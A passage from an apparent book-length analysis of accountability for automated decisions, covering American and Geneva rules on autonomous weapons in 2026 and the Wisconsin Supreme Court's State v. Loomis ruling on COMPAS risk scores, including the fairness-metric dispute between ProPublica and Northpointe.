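Crootof's proposal would compensate families after an attack. Rules on weapons apply earlier, when an army decides whether to buy a weapon, what limits to give it and when to launch it. The United States defence department has had such rules for autonomous weapons since 2012, as internal policy. In September 2026, an expert group in Geneva agreed on elements for an international instrument, which isn't yet law. Both texts deal mainly with autonomy in execution, meaning weapons that pick their own targets on a mission people gave them. The Geneva group also negotiated a provision on weapons that change the mission.

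### The American directive

The Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023 and kept its definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. A weapon still counts if its operator can override it, so the Patriot, which has an automatic mode, qualifies. The department classed a weapon as semi-autonomous if its makers intended it to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator had selected.

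The directive's central requirement was that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that "appropriate" is a flexible term, since the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander could meet the requirement by deciding where, when and why to release a weapon, without anybody approving the particular target. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that American policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although some news reports had said it did. Senior officials hadn't confirmed whether the United States was developing any, and had said only that it might be compelled to if its competitors did.

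After a wrongful strike, it would be hard to show that anyone had exercised less than "appropriate" judgment. Compliance with other parts of the directive is easier to check. Designers had to make a weapon complete its attacks within a period and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, or break off or ask for further input if it couldn't. An investigator can compare what the weapon did, as recorded in its log, with the orders. If machine learning changed how a weapon operated, it had to be tested again.

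Senior officials also had to approve new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces received them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff took part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The deputy secretary could waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The reviews are useful for accountability because somebody identifiable approves the design, whereas the published findings on the Patriot shootdowns did not include the name of anyone who had done so.

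The department exempted several kinds of weapon from these reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode and weapons, such as jammers, that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. It also exempted supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they don't select people as targets. A Patriot battery protecting a base from missiles appears to fit this exemption. Treating such defences more leniently makes sense because they have to be fast and shooting down a missile normally kills nobody. But an exemption based on the intended target gives no protection when the weapon misidentifies what it is shooting at, as happened in 2003 when Patriots that were supposed to be firing at missiles killed three allied airmen.

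Under the directive, anyone who authorised, directed or operated one of these weapons had to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. That makes commanders and operators answerable to their superiors, but it gives a bereaved family abroad no claim. A defence secretary can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

### Agreement in Geneva

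The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group worked by consensus, so any one government could block a sentence. It adopted its report on 4 September 2026, and the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

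The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report the following week at a preparatory meeting for the convention's review conference. According to the meeting's automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the report had five main parts: a characterisation of these weapons, the application of humanitarian law, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility. He called the result "monumental" but said every delegation had made difficult concessions.

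Delegations were still changing the text on the last day, so an earlier draft shows what they were negotiating over but not always what they adopted.

### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 of the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterised an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Shortly before the group adopted the final version, In den Bosch read out how members had agreed to understand the paragraph. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" govern the whole characterisation, so the test is what a system can do. The group had considered and rejected proposals based on the purpose of a system's design or its primary function.

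A Patriot therefore counts as autonomous even while its crew run it in semi-automatic mode, because it could fire without them. The capability test also stops a manufacturer from avoiding the rules by describing an autonomous function as a backup. It is less clear whether a weapon has the capability if the manufacturer has locked the function in software and the customer would need an update to use it.

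Paragraph 25 also distinguishes a "specific group of targets" from a class of targets. In den Bosch explained that a specific group is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A weapon remains within the characterisation if people give it only a category and it determines which objects in that category to attack. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon makes a similar distinction with the term "specific target groups".

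The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile shows the difference. Suppose officers have found three enemy frigates sailing together and launch a missile that can attack only that formation. The missile may choose which frigate to hit, but people have decided that these ships are the target. If the officers instead send a missile to search an area of sea for any ship that matches its library of enemy warships, they have approved a description, and the missile finds the ships that fit it. The table applies the Chair's explanation to these missiles and to systems from earlier cases. The classifications are inferences, since the group didn't rule on particular weapons.

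| System | What it can do without a person | Within paragraph 25? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot in semi-automatic mode | Identify and fire at a target, if the crew change the mode | Yes |
| Missile limited to a formation that officers identified | Choose a ship within the formation | No |
| Missile that can search for a class of warship | Choose which warships to attack | Yes, probably even when officers send it against one formation |
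| Remotely piloted drone whose pilot selects the target and fires | Fly a route | No |
| Lavender or Maven | Propose people or places to attack | No |

The last row leaves a large gap in both rules. Because an officer approves each strike, neither Lavender nor Maven is an autonomous weapon under the Geneva text or the American directive. An army could avoid both rules by having an officer spend 20 seconds on each name. Under the December draft, states were to take measures against automation bias only for autonomous weapons, although the bias is at least as dangerous where a person's approval is the main safeguard.

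### Weapons that change their own mission

One provision of the December 2025 draft comes close to a rule on autonomy in intent. It says states should ensure that a weapon can't significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time. On 3 September 2026, In den Bosch told delegates that he had changed the wording to "material" throughout, because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. The provision was paragraph 37(d) in the transcript of that session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), and had become 36(d) by the next day. Human Rights Watch (2026) summarised the safeguard more strictly, as an assurance that only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters, and urged states to keep it.

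Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy radar vehicles in a valley during the next two hours. Choosing a route or which radar to attack first is execution. If the drone calculates that bombing a fuel depot would weaken the enemy more and adds the depot to its list, it has materially changed its mission, and the provision requires a person to intervene. This applies even if the drone's final goal is still the one people gave it, to weaken the enemy's air defences. So the rule also covers some intermediate goals, which is sensible because the people at the depot are in the same danger whether the drone changed its final goal or only its plan.

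"Material" leaves room for small changes, which can add up. If the drone widens its search area by 1% every ten minutes, no single step looks material, but after two hours the area is almost 13% larger. A careful army would measure each change against the parameters a person last approved, not against the drone's previous setting. Learning raises a similar problem. The written order may still be to attack radar vehicles after a morning of experience has led the drone to classify delivery vans as radar vehicles. The drafters' mention of machine learning suggests they wanted to cover such a case.

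Sparrow's imaginary aircraft would break this rule if it bombed surrendering soldiers out of revenge, since its orders didn't include revenge. But if it killed them to avoid having to guard them, it might stay within all its mission parameters. Other provisions would have to prevent that, such as the same draft's ban on using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires.

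On 4 September, Türkiye's delegate said paragraph 36(d) doesn't rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, including functions for self-protection and navigation. This is plainly right about navigation, because a weapon that needed permission for every turn would not be autonomous in any useful sense. Self-protection could be a much wider permission. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were defending themselves. Allowing a drone to dodge a missile raises no concern, but if it may attack whatever it classifies as a threat, its operators have authorised targets that none of them has considered.

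A person's intervention may also be a weak safeguard. The drone could propose the fuel depot and an operator could accept with one tap, as a tired recruiter or intelligence officer might accept a ranking. The rule would at least leave a record of who changed the mission. The measures for control would determine whether that person had the time and information to judge the change.

### Limits on targets, time and area

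The December draft required the people responsible for a weapon to be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately. One way to do this was to limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of attacks the weapon could make on its own. A state also had to ensure that someone could deactivate the weapon in time, or that it could destroy or disable itself.

These limits can reduce mistakes even if they don't improve the weapon's sensors. Suppose a weapon searches 100 square kilometres that contain five civilian lorries per square kilometre, and it mistakes one lorry in 200 for a missile launcher. It will encounter 500 lorries and misidentify about 2.5 of them. If its operator confines it to ten square kilometres, the expected number falls to 0.25. A limit of one attack would also stop it from striking two lorries, however many it misidentified. The person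 who sets the area and the number of attacks is choosing how many mistakes the weapon has the chance to make, and can fairly be asked to explain that choice.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted a stricter limit on targets. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to restore a restriction from earlier drafts that limited targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets through their use, purpose or location. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be full of commuters by the time the weapon arrives. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object between launch and impact.

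The ICRC also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, a ban the July 2026 draft lacked. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such a weapon wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worried that police forces and armed groups would acquire the weapons. The ban would cover Sparrow's case. Sending the aircraft to attack people would itself be unlawful, so nobody would have to establish whether it meant to kill prisoners.

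An officer can't fully verify a target by setting limits in advance. Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and identifying the particular person or object (individuation). Sari argues that the duty applies to the specific thing the weapon selects, so nobody can completely fulfil it when activating the weapon. An officer can decide beforehand that enemy radars are lawful targets and that the weapon recognises them reliably, but she can't know that the object it will find an hour later is one of those radars.

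If Sari is right, tighter limits reduce the difficulty but don't remove it. The officer may be confident enough about anything the weapon could find over open sea an hour after a reconnaissance flight, but she almost certainly couldn't be in a town. This gives a practical meaning to the idea that control depends on context, which was one of the most disputed parts of the negotiation.

### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

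In December 2025 the draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which had already replaced the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control". UNODA, the UN disarmament office, listed an event for the September session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. In den Bosch had asked delegations in 2025 what the new phrase implied. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, one possibility he raised was that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selected and engaged a target.

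The ICRC's working paper of August 2026 used the phrase "human judgement and control". The draft of 3 September no longer had the word "human" before "control". A speaker from Nottingham University asked the group to put the word back, and Human Rights Watch also wanted "human" to apply to both "judgement" and "control". But Türkiye spoke of "control and human judgment" the day the group adopted its report, and In den Bosch used the same words when he presented it.

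The new word order changes what the phrase can mean. In "human judgement and control", the adjective naturally covers both nouns. In "control and human judgement", it covers only judgement, so a government could argue that software controls the weapon by keeping it within its boundaries, as long as a human exercised judgement at some point. But the speaker for the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots thought the 3 September draft still recognised that people exercise control. The Nottingham speaker noted that a paragraph on accountability kept the phrase "a responsible chain of human command and control", which supports the coalition's reading, though a state that wanted more freedom could still quote "control and human judgement".

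American policy had long emphasised judgement. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes a domestic framework designed to make autonomous weapons comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution, and the 2023 directive's main test was "appropriate levels of human judgment". Under this approach, control is one way to comply with the law, not a separate duty. This suits fast defensive weapons, whose operators have to exercise judgement before the attack. Its weakness is that judgement is much harder to verify than control. An engineer can show that an operator can stop a missile, but a tribunal may have only the operator's word that she thought carefully about launching it.

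At the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate called human control an important element in complying with humanitarian law, but said that states should choose its specific forms and methods. He saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and argued that these weapons had big advantages for humanitarian law. If each army can define control for itself, an outside investigator can establish only whether the army followed its own definition.

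Türkiye similarly put on record that references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing humanitarian law, and don't require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The second point is hard to dispute, and few supporters of meaningful human control ask for constant control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions of tracking and tracing, for example, allow a weapon to act alone. The first point matters more, because if the references add nothing to existing law, the legal limits on these weapons are still the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution that applied at Minab.

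### What disappeared in the last week

Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations. Its delegate said that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Austria didn't name those delegations, and it still joined the consensus.

The best-documented deletion is the old paragraph 34. The equivalent provision in the December draft called on states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that they couldn't use lawfully, except for small numbers kept for training and for developing countermeasures. On 3 September, In den Bosch explained that some delegations wouldn't accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. He removed the paragraph and left the subject to future negotiations.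 Cuba said that a majority in the room had supported the paragraph. Germany, New Zealand, Chile and the Philippines, among others, regretted its removal.

After the deletion, accountability under the rule begins with the army that launches a weapon. A rule that also covered manufacture and transfer would have applied to a government that let a company build an unlawful weapon and sell it to somebody else. The text still includes legal reviews of new weapons, which can identify some of these cases, but the state that conducts the review is usually the one that wants the weapon.

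Sri Lanka objected to another change in the draft of 3 September, the words "as feasible" in a paragraph on exercising human judgement, because an army in heavy fighting could say that monitoring its weapons hadn't been feasible. Stop Killer Robots feared that governments would treat the measures for control as options to choose from. The draft also dropped the requirement for explainability, although it kept reliability, predictability and traceability. The Nottingham speaker defined traceability as recording and reconstructing what a weapon received as input and what it did, and explainability as understanding its behaviour. In court, a traceable weapon's log could show that it hit a bus at 10:42, but the log alone may not help anyone explain why it took the bus for a missile launcher.

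In a smaller dispute, Russia asked the group to restore wording that humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used". The United States objected that some rules do depend on technology, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons, and offered a narrower phrase. The American point is legally correct. Russia's wording fits its wider position, because it is easier to argue against new law if existing law already covers autonomous weapons more completely.

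### Responsibility stays with people

The December draft stated that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", and that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons. Peru welcomed the same principle in the 3 September draft. According to the Lieber Institute, the eleven guiding principles the group adopted in 2019, drafted with American help, already ruled out delegating human responsibility for compliance to machines.

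This rules out the aircraft itself as the responsible party in Sparrow's story. An army couldn't answer a complaint by saying that the weapon had decided, just as Air Canada couldn't blame its chatbot. But the principle doesn't identify the responsible person or establish the knowledge or intent that a war crime conviction usually requires. The December wording makes people responsible for "their decisions", so an officer who launches a weapon is responsible for launching it with those limits, in that place, on the information she had. If all of that was reasonable and the weapon still destroyed a bus, the text doesn't require anyone to compensate the passengers.

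The other measures in the December draft are more useful to an investigator. They included a responsible chain of human command, training, clear instructions and interfaces that operators can understand. States also needed effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that might have broken the law. In den Bosch said he had cut one of the last paragraphs to its essence in the September draft so that it didn't interfere in internal matters. Judging by the order of the December text, this was probably the paragraph on investigations. That would be a serious loss, since the Patriot and Minab cases both show how much accountability depends on whether an armed force publishes its own inquiry's findings.

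Türkiye's statement shows how little a consensus text may commit a government to. Its delegate said that "must" in the text reflects only obligations each state already has, and that accepting it doesn't mean recognising settled customary law. Türkiye hasn't joined the First Additional Protocol, which contains the written duty to verify targets. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

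### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group had recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus on future work. Austria wanted the conference to start negotiations on a protocol, and argued that another mandate for discussion wouldn't resolve anything. The conference met in Geneva for five days in November. The Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, reported that most countries supported a legally binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop".

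The result is a two-year mandate, until late 2028, for a group of governmental experts to develop an instrument. A News reports that the group may also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

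The ICRC regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that humanitarian law already applies to these weapons. The convention still lacks a protocol with specific prohibitions and restrictions for them. Until there is one, a prosecutor or a bereaved family has to rely on the general rules, which require an army to take precautions but don't specify how large an area a weapon may search, or for how long.

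The ICRC also reminded governments that, in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. Those states could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where no single government could block it. Russia has said that moving the discussion elsewhere would be counterproductive. A treaty that Russia and the United States refused to join wouldn't bind either of them, though it might make the same weapons harder for their allies to buy.

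## State v. Loomis: a risk score at sentencing

A judge has to give reasons for a sentence, and a higher court can review them. This puts a convicted defendant in a better position than the family of someone killed in an air strike, who can rarely make an army explain how it picked the target. Eric Loomis sought such a review to challenge a risk score that a private company's software had calculated with a secret formula. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) recounts his case and sets conditions on how the state's judges may use such scores.

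### The charges, the score and the sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. Loomis said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, two of the less serious charges. The prosecution dropped the other three, but under the plea agreement the judge could still consider them.

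Before sentencing, the judge received a background report on Loomis with an assessment from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool made by the company Northpointe. Loomis scored as high-risk on all three of its scales, which covered reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The report warned against using risk scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how harshly to punish them, but the prosecutor told the judge that the scores were factors in determining the sentence.

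Judge Scott Horne refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under earlier supervision, and the risk assessment. He also treated the shooting as a serious aggravating factor because he found the prosecution's version more believable. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision after release, a total of 11 years out of a possible 17 and a half.

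Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that Judge Horne didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne answered that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

### What COMPAS takes in and puts out

According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, COMPAS uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, later objected that not all of them affect the risk score. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* explains that most concern a person's needs, such as housing or treatment. The risk score depends largely on criminal history and, to a limited extent, on things that can change, such as drug use and criminal associates. COMPAS reports each risk as a number from 1 to 10.

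A high risk score means that a defendant resembles a group of people who often went on to reoffend. Insurers use similar reasoning when they charge a young driver more because young drivers as a group have more accidents. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections explains that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never been violent. The department expects its staff to disagree with about one score in ten.

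Northpointe built COMPAS for corrections staff. In a 2012 field guide, the company said the tool was meant to be used alongside professional judgement to help place offenders in the community and manage their cases. Wisconsin adopted it statewide that year for its corrections officers. A probation officer can respond to a high score by arranging drug treatment or more frequent meetings, but a judge can respond by sending someone to prison, which the tool's designers hadn't planned for.

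Northpointe sells COMPAS and treats the formula as a trade secret, so neither competitors nor defence lawyers can examine it. The company told ProPublica that the formula includes education and employment, but wouldn't share the calculations. Northpointe knew how its formula weighed each factor and chose not to publish it, whereas in the problem Matthias described, engineers can't look up what a neural network has learned.

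### Three arguments about due process

Loomis argued that using the score to sentence him violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He said that he couldn't check the score's accuracy, that his sentence was based on data about a group rather than on him as an individual, and that the score took his gender into account.

On accuracy, the court pointed out that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, including his 12 arrests, and use other evidence to argue that the score was wrong. But if he had shown that one of those arrests was a clerical error, neither he nor the judge could have worked out whether correcting it would lower his score. The court also noted that the judge had seen only the same assessment as Loomis. That equal access is fair, but it doesn't make the score more reliable.

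The court agreed that a sentence determined by group data might violate due process, but it thought a judge who considered the score among other factors would have more complete information.

The argument about gender showed how little the parties and the court knew about how COMPAS worked. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor. The state believed that it scored men and women the same way, then compared each person with others of the same sex. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, but it did not establish which account was right.

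The Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They also may not treat it as the determining factor in deciding whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

These limits are hard to apply because the court also allowed judges to use low scores to divert people from prison. Suppose two burglars with similar records would both otherwise go to prison, and the judge gives probation to the one with the low score. The score has then determined which of them goes to prison, even though the judge used it only to spare one of them.

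Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, headed its announcement, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". The evidence that Judge Horne had not relied on the score was mostly his own word. The court found that he gave it "little or no weight", although he had named it among his reasons for refusing probation. Given his view of the shooting, he may well have been right that the score made no difference. But nobody could test his claim, and he made it after Loomis had challenged the sentence.

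### Written warnings about a secret method

The court required every background report containing a COMPAS assessment to list the limits on its use and give judges five cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked its property rights to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS classifies a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high-risk.
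- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings apply to every score, so they give a judge who can't inspect the method a reason to trust all scores less, but no way to tell which ones are inaccurate. Suppose she sees a score of 8 for a black defendant and reads the caution about minorities. She can't tell whether his score is too high, and if she discounted it because he is black, she would be sentencing him partly by race, which due process forbids. She also can't tell from the caution about the national sample whether Wisconsin scores are likely to be too high or too low.

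Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the strengths and weaknesses of COMPAS and its relevance to the defendant. She admitted that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. The court "needed all the help it could get," she wrote, but it had refused, without explanation, Northpointe's offer to submit a brief about the tool's history and accuracy.

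### Who was accountable to Loomis

COMPAS had no autonomy in setting goals and very little in carrying them out, because it applied a formula and a judge decided the sentence. Several people and organisations contributed to that sentence, but Loomis could question only some of their choices.

| Choice | Who made it | What Loomis could challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The factors, their weights and the risk labels | Northpointe | Only the resulting score |
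| Using COMPAS without validating it for Wisconsin | Department of Corrections | The score's use at his own sentencing |
| The record of his past | Department of Corrections | The 21 answers in the report |
| Presenting the score as a reason for the sentence | Prosecutor | The argument, in court |
| Refusing probation and setting the sentence | Judge | The sentence, on appeal |

Only the judge had to justify the sentence to Loomis, and he couldn't explain the score. The state defended the sentence on appeal, but its lawyers didn't know how COMPAS worked either. Northpointe knew, but it wasn't a party to the case and owed Loomis no explanation. Nobody had to justify the formula, even though people had chosen every part of it.

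### Two ways to count mistakes

Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, where courts used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from 2013 and 2014 with defendants' criminal records over the next two years. It counted a new arrest as reoffending and treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk". The main comparison covered 7,214 people.

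| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk score among people who didn't reoffend | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| Low score among people who did reoffend | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Reoffending among people with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe based its defence on the last row. Chouldechova (2017) recounts in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the company replied that a higher-risk score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder from outside the company, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

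Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had overstated the false alarms by counting medium scores as higher risk. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that counting only high scores made the disparity worse, with black defendants who didn't reoffend three times as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk.

ProPublica made a mistake in assembling its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the error had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. But it barely changed the rates in the table's first two rows, because each is a share of only the people who reoffended or only those who didn't, so the relative size of the two groups doesn't affect it. The disparity ProPublica reported therefore remains after the correction.

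### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' figures are connected by an equation:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here *p* is the share of a group who reoffend. PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of people with a high-risk score who reoffend. FPR (false positive rate) is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk score. FNR (false negative rate) is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk score.

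The equation follows from counting people. Take 1,000 defendants, half of whom will reoffend, and a tool with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35. The tool gives high-risk scores to 65% of the 500 reoffenders, or 325 people. Those 325 are 60% of everyone with a high-risk score, so about 217 people who won't reoffend must also have one, which is about 43% of the 500 non-reoffenders.

In a second hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, 30% will reoffend, and the tool has the same PPV and FNR. It correctly identifies 195 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly gives high-risk scores to 130 of the 700 others, or about 19%. Defendants who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be wrongly scored as high-risk in the first group, although a high-risk score is equally likely to be correct in both.

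In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With rates this different, an imperfect tool can't equalise all three measures. The table shows what happens to the group with the 50% reoffending rate if the designer equalises two of the measures and leaves the other group's figures unchanged.

| What the designer equalises | PPV | FNR | FPR |
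|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 60% | 35% | 43% |
| FNR and FPR | 78% | 35% | 19% |
| PPV and FPR | 60% | 72% | 19% |
| *The group with a 30% rate, in every case* | *60%* | *35%* | *19%* |

If the designer equalises both error rates, a high-risk score means a 78% chance of reoffending in one group and only 60% in the other. Members of the second group could complain that courts treat them as dangerous on weaker evidence. If the designer instead equalises the false positive rate and the positive predictive value (the share of people scored high-risk who reoffend), the tool misses 72% of the reoffenders in the first group, and their future victims could complain.

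Someone has to choose among these before any judge sees a score. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, so the choice can't be derived from the equation. She also shows how the choice affects punishment. Suppose a high-risk score adds 12 months to a sentence. With ProPublica's error rates, black defendants who wouldn't have reoffended would serve an average of about 2.6 months longer than their white counterparts (12 months times the 21.4-percentage-point gap in false positive rates).

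The reoffending rates also depend on what people choose to count as reoffending. New arrests are easier to record than new crimes, but they depend on where police patrol and whom they stop. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, *p* will be too high for that group, and even a tool that predicts arrests accurately will overstate its members' risk of committing crimes.

Designers must also decide where to put the cut-off. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. The threshold formula would then put the cut-off anywhere from a 28% chance of reoffending down to about 6%. A high score also exaggerated women's risk compared with men's. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men with high scores reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of women did. Northpointe offered a separate test for women,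 which Broward County didn't use.

The legal scholar Eaglin argues that such decisions involve judgements about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment, and that developers make them "in the absence of law" although their interests differ from the public's. Her point applies even to an honest and competent company. Northpointe could reasonably defend the measure it preferred, but no legislature or court had asked it to choose that measure.

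### Condemnation and public control

Sentencing is also a way to tell the offender, the victim and everyone else how wrong the crime was. This condemnation has to come from someone. *Justice by Algorithm*, a philosophical paper on sentencing, argues that such condemnation is valuable because it shows victims that their community takes their rights seriously.

The paper describes two hypothetical judges. Judge Judy weighs each case herself, while Judge Joe always adopts the recommendation of a program that performs as well as she does. Joe can be asked why he trusts the program, but he has no reasons of his own for giving one burglar four years and another two. If the program has a hidden racial bias that Joe doesn't share, the biased sentences don't express his values. Joe's sentences aren't his own decisions in the relevant sense, so they can't express his condemnation.

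One remedy would be for the judge to understand the recommendation and make up her own mind. The paper argues that this may not be enough, because a company may keep its method secret and judges may trust it too much. Developers could have the necessary control instead, since they decide which offenders the program treats more harshly. But a private company has no standing to condemn anyone on the public's behalf. The paper therefore proposes "meaningful public control", which requires judges or other people acting for the political community to have meaningful control over sentencing decisions. A private company could still write the software if public bodies closely specified what it should do.

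Unlike Judge Joe, Horne gave his own reasons and said the score didn't affect the sentence. But if judges are supposed to use COMPAS that way, the score's purpose is unclear. If the score does affect sentences, it can also distort the condemnation they express, because risk concerns what someone may do next, not how wrong his crime was. Suppose two men commit the same robbery and one gets an extra year because of his score. To the public and the victims, the longer sentence looks like stronger condemnation of the same act.

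Public control would be practical for a tool like COMPAS. Wisconsin could choose the factors, decide which error rates to equalise between groups, publish the formula and pay a company to maintain it. The resulting tool might not be much less accurate. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests performed as well as COMPAS.

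### Judges are opaque too

The obvious reply is that nobody can inspect a judge's mind. In an earlier case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court warned against conclusions about human nature that "seem to be intuitively correct at the moment". It noted in *Loomis* that decisions about treatment and supervision had often depended on a judge's intuition or an officer's habits. *Justice by Algorithm* itself cites a study that found judges more likely to make favourable parole decisions just after lunch. Even if that result doesn't hold up, two judges can sentence similar crimes very differently, while a formula gives the same score to everyone with the same answers.

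Consistency is an advantage, and it makes a formula easier to test. ProPublica could measure COMPAS's errors without seeing the calculations, because it had thousands of scores from the same tool. Few judges sentence enough comparable people for such a test. But consistency also means that a badly chosen weight affects every defendant in the state, while one judge's prejudice affects only the people who come before that judge.

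The comparison doesn't justify keeping the formula secret, though. Northpointe could publish it, whereas a judge may not know the true causes of her decision. She can still give reasons that an appeal court can reject. Statistical tests can show how often the tool is wrong about people like Loomis, but not which facts raised his score or whether any of those facts was wrong.

### The law after Loomis

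Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* reports that the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017. This left the Wisconsin ruling in place without endorsing it, and the ruling doesn't bind courts in other states. The same month, in *State v. Walls*, the Kansas Court of Appeals took a stricter view of a different risk assessment. It held that a judge had violated a defendant's right to due process by refusing him access to the full assessment used to set the conditions of his probation.

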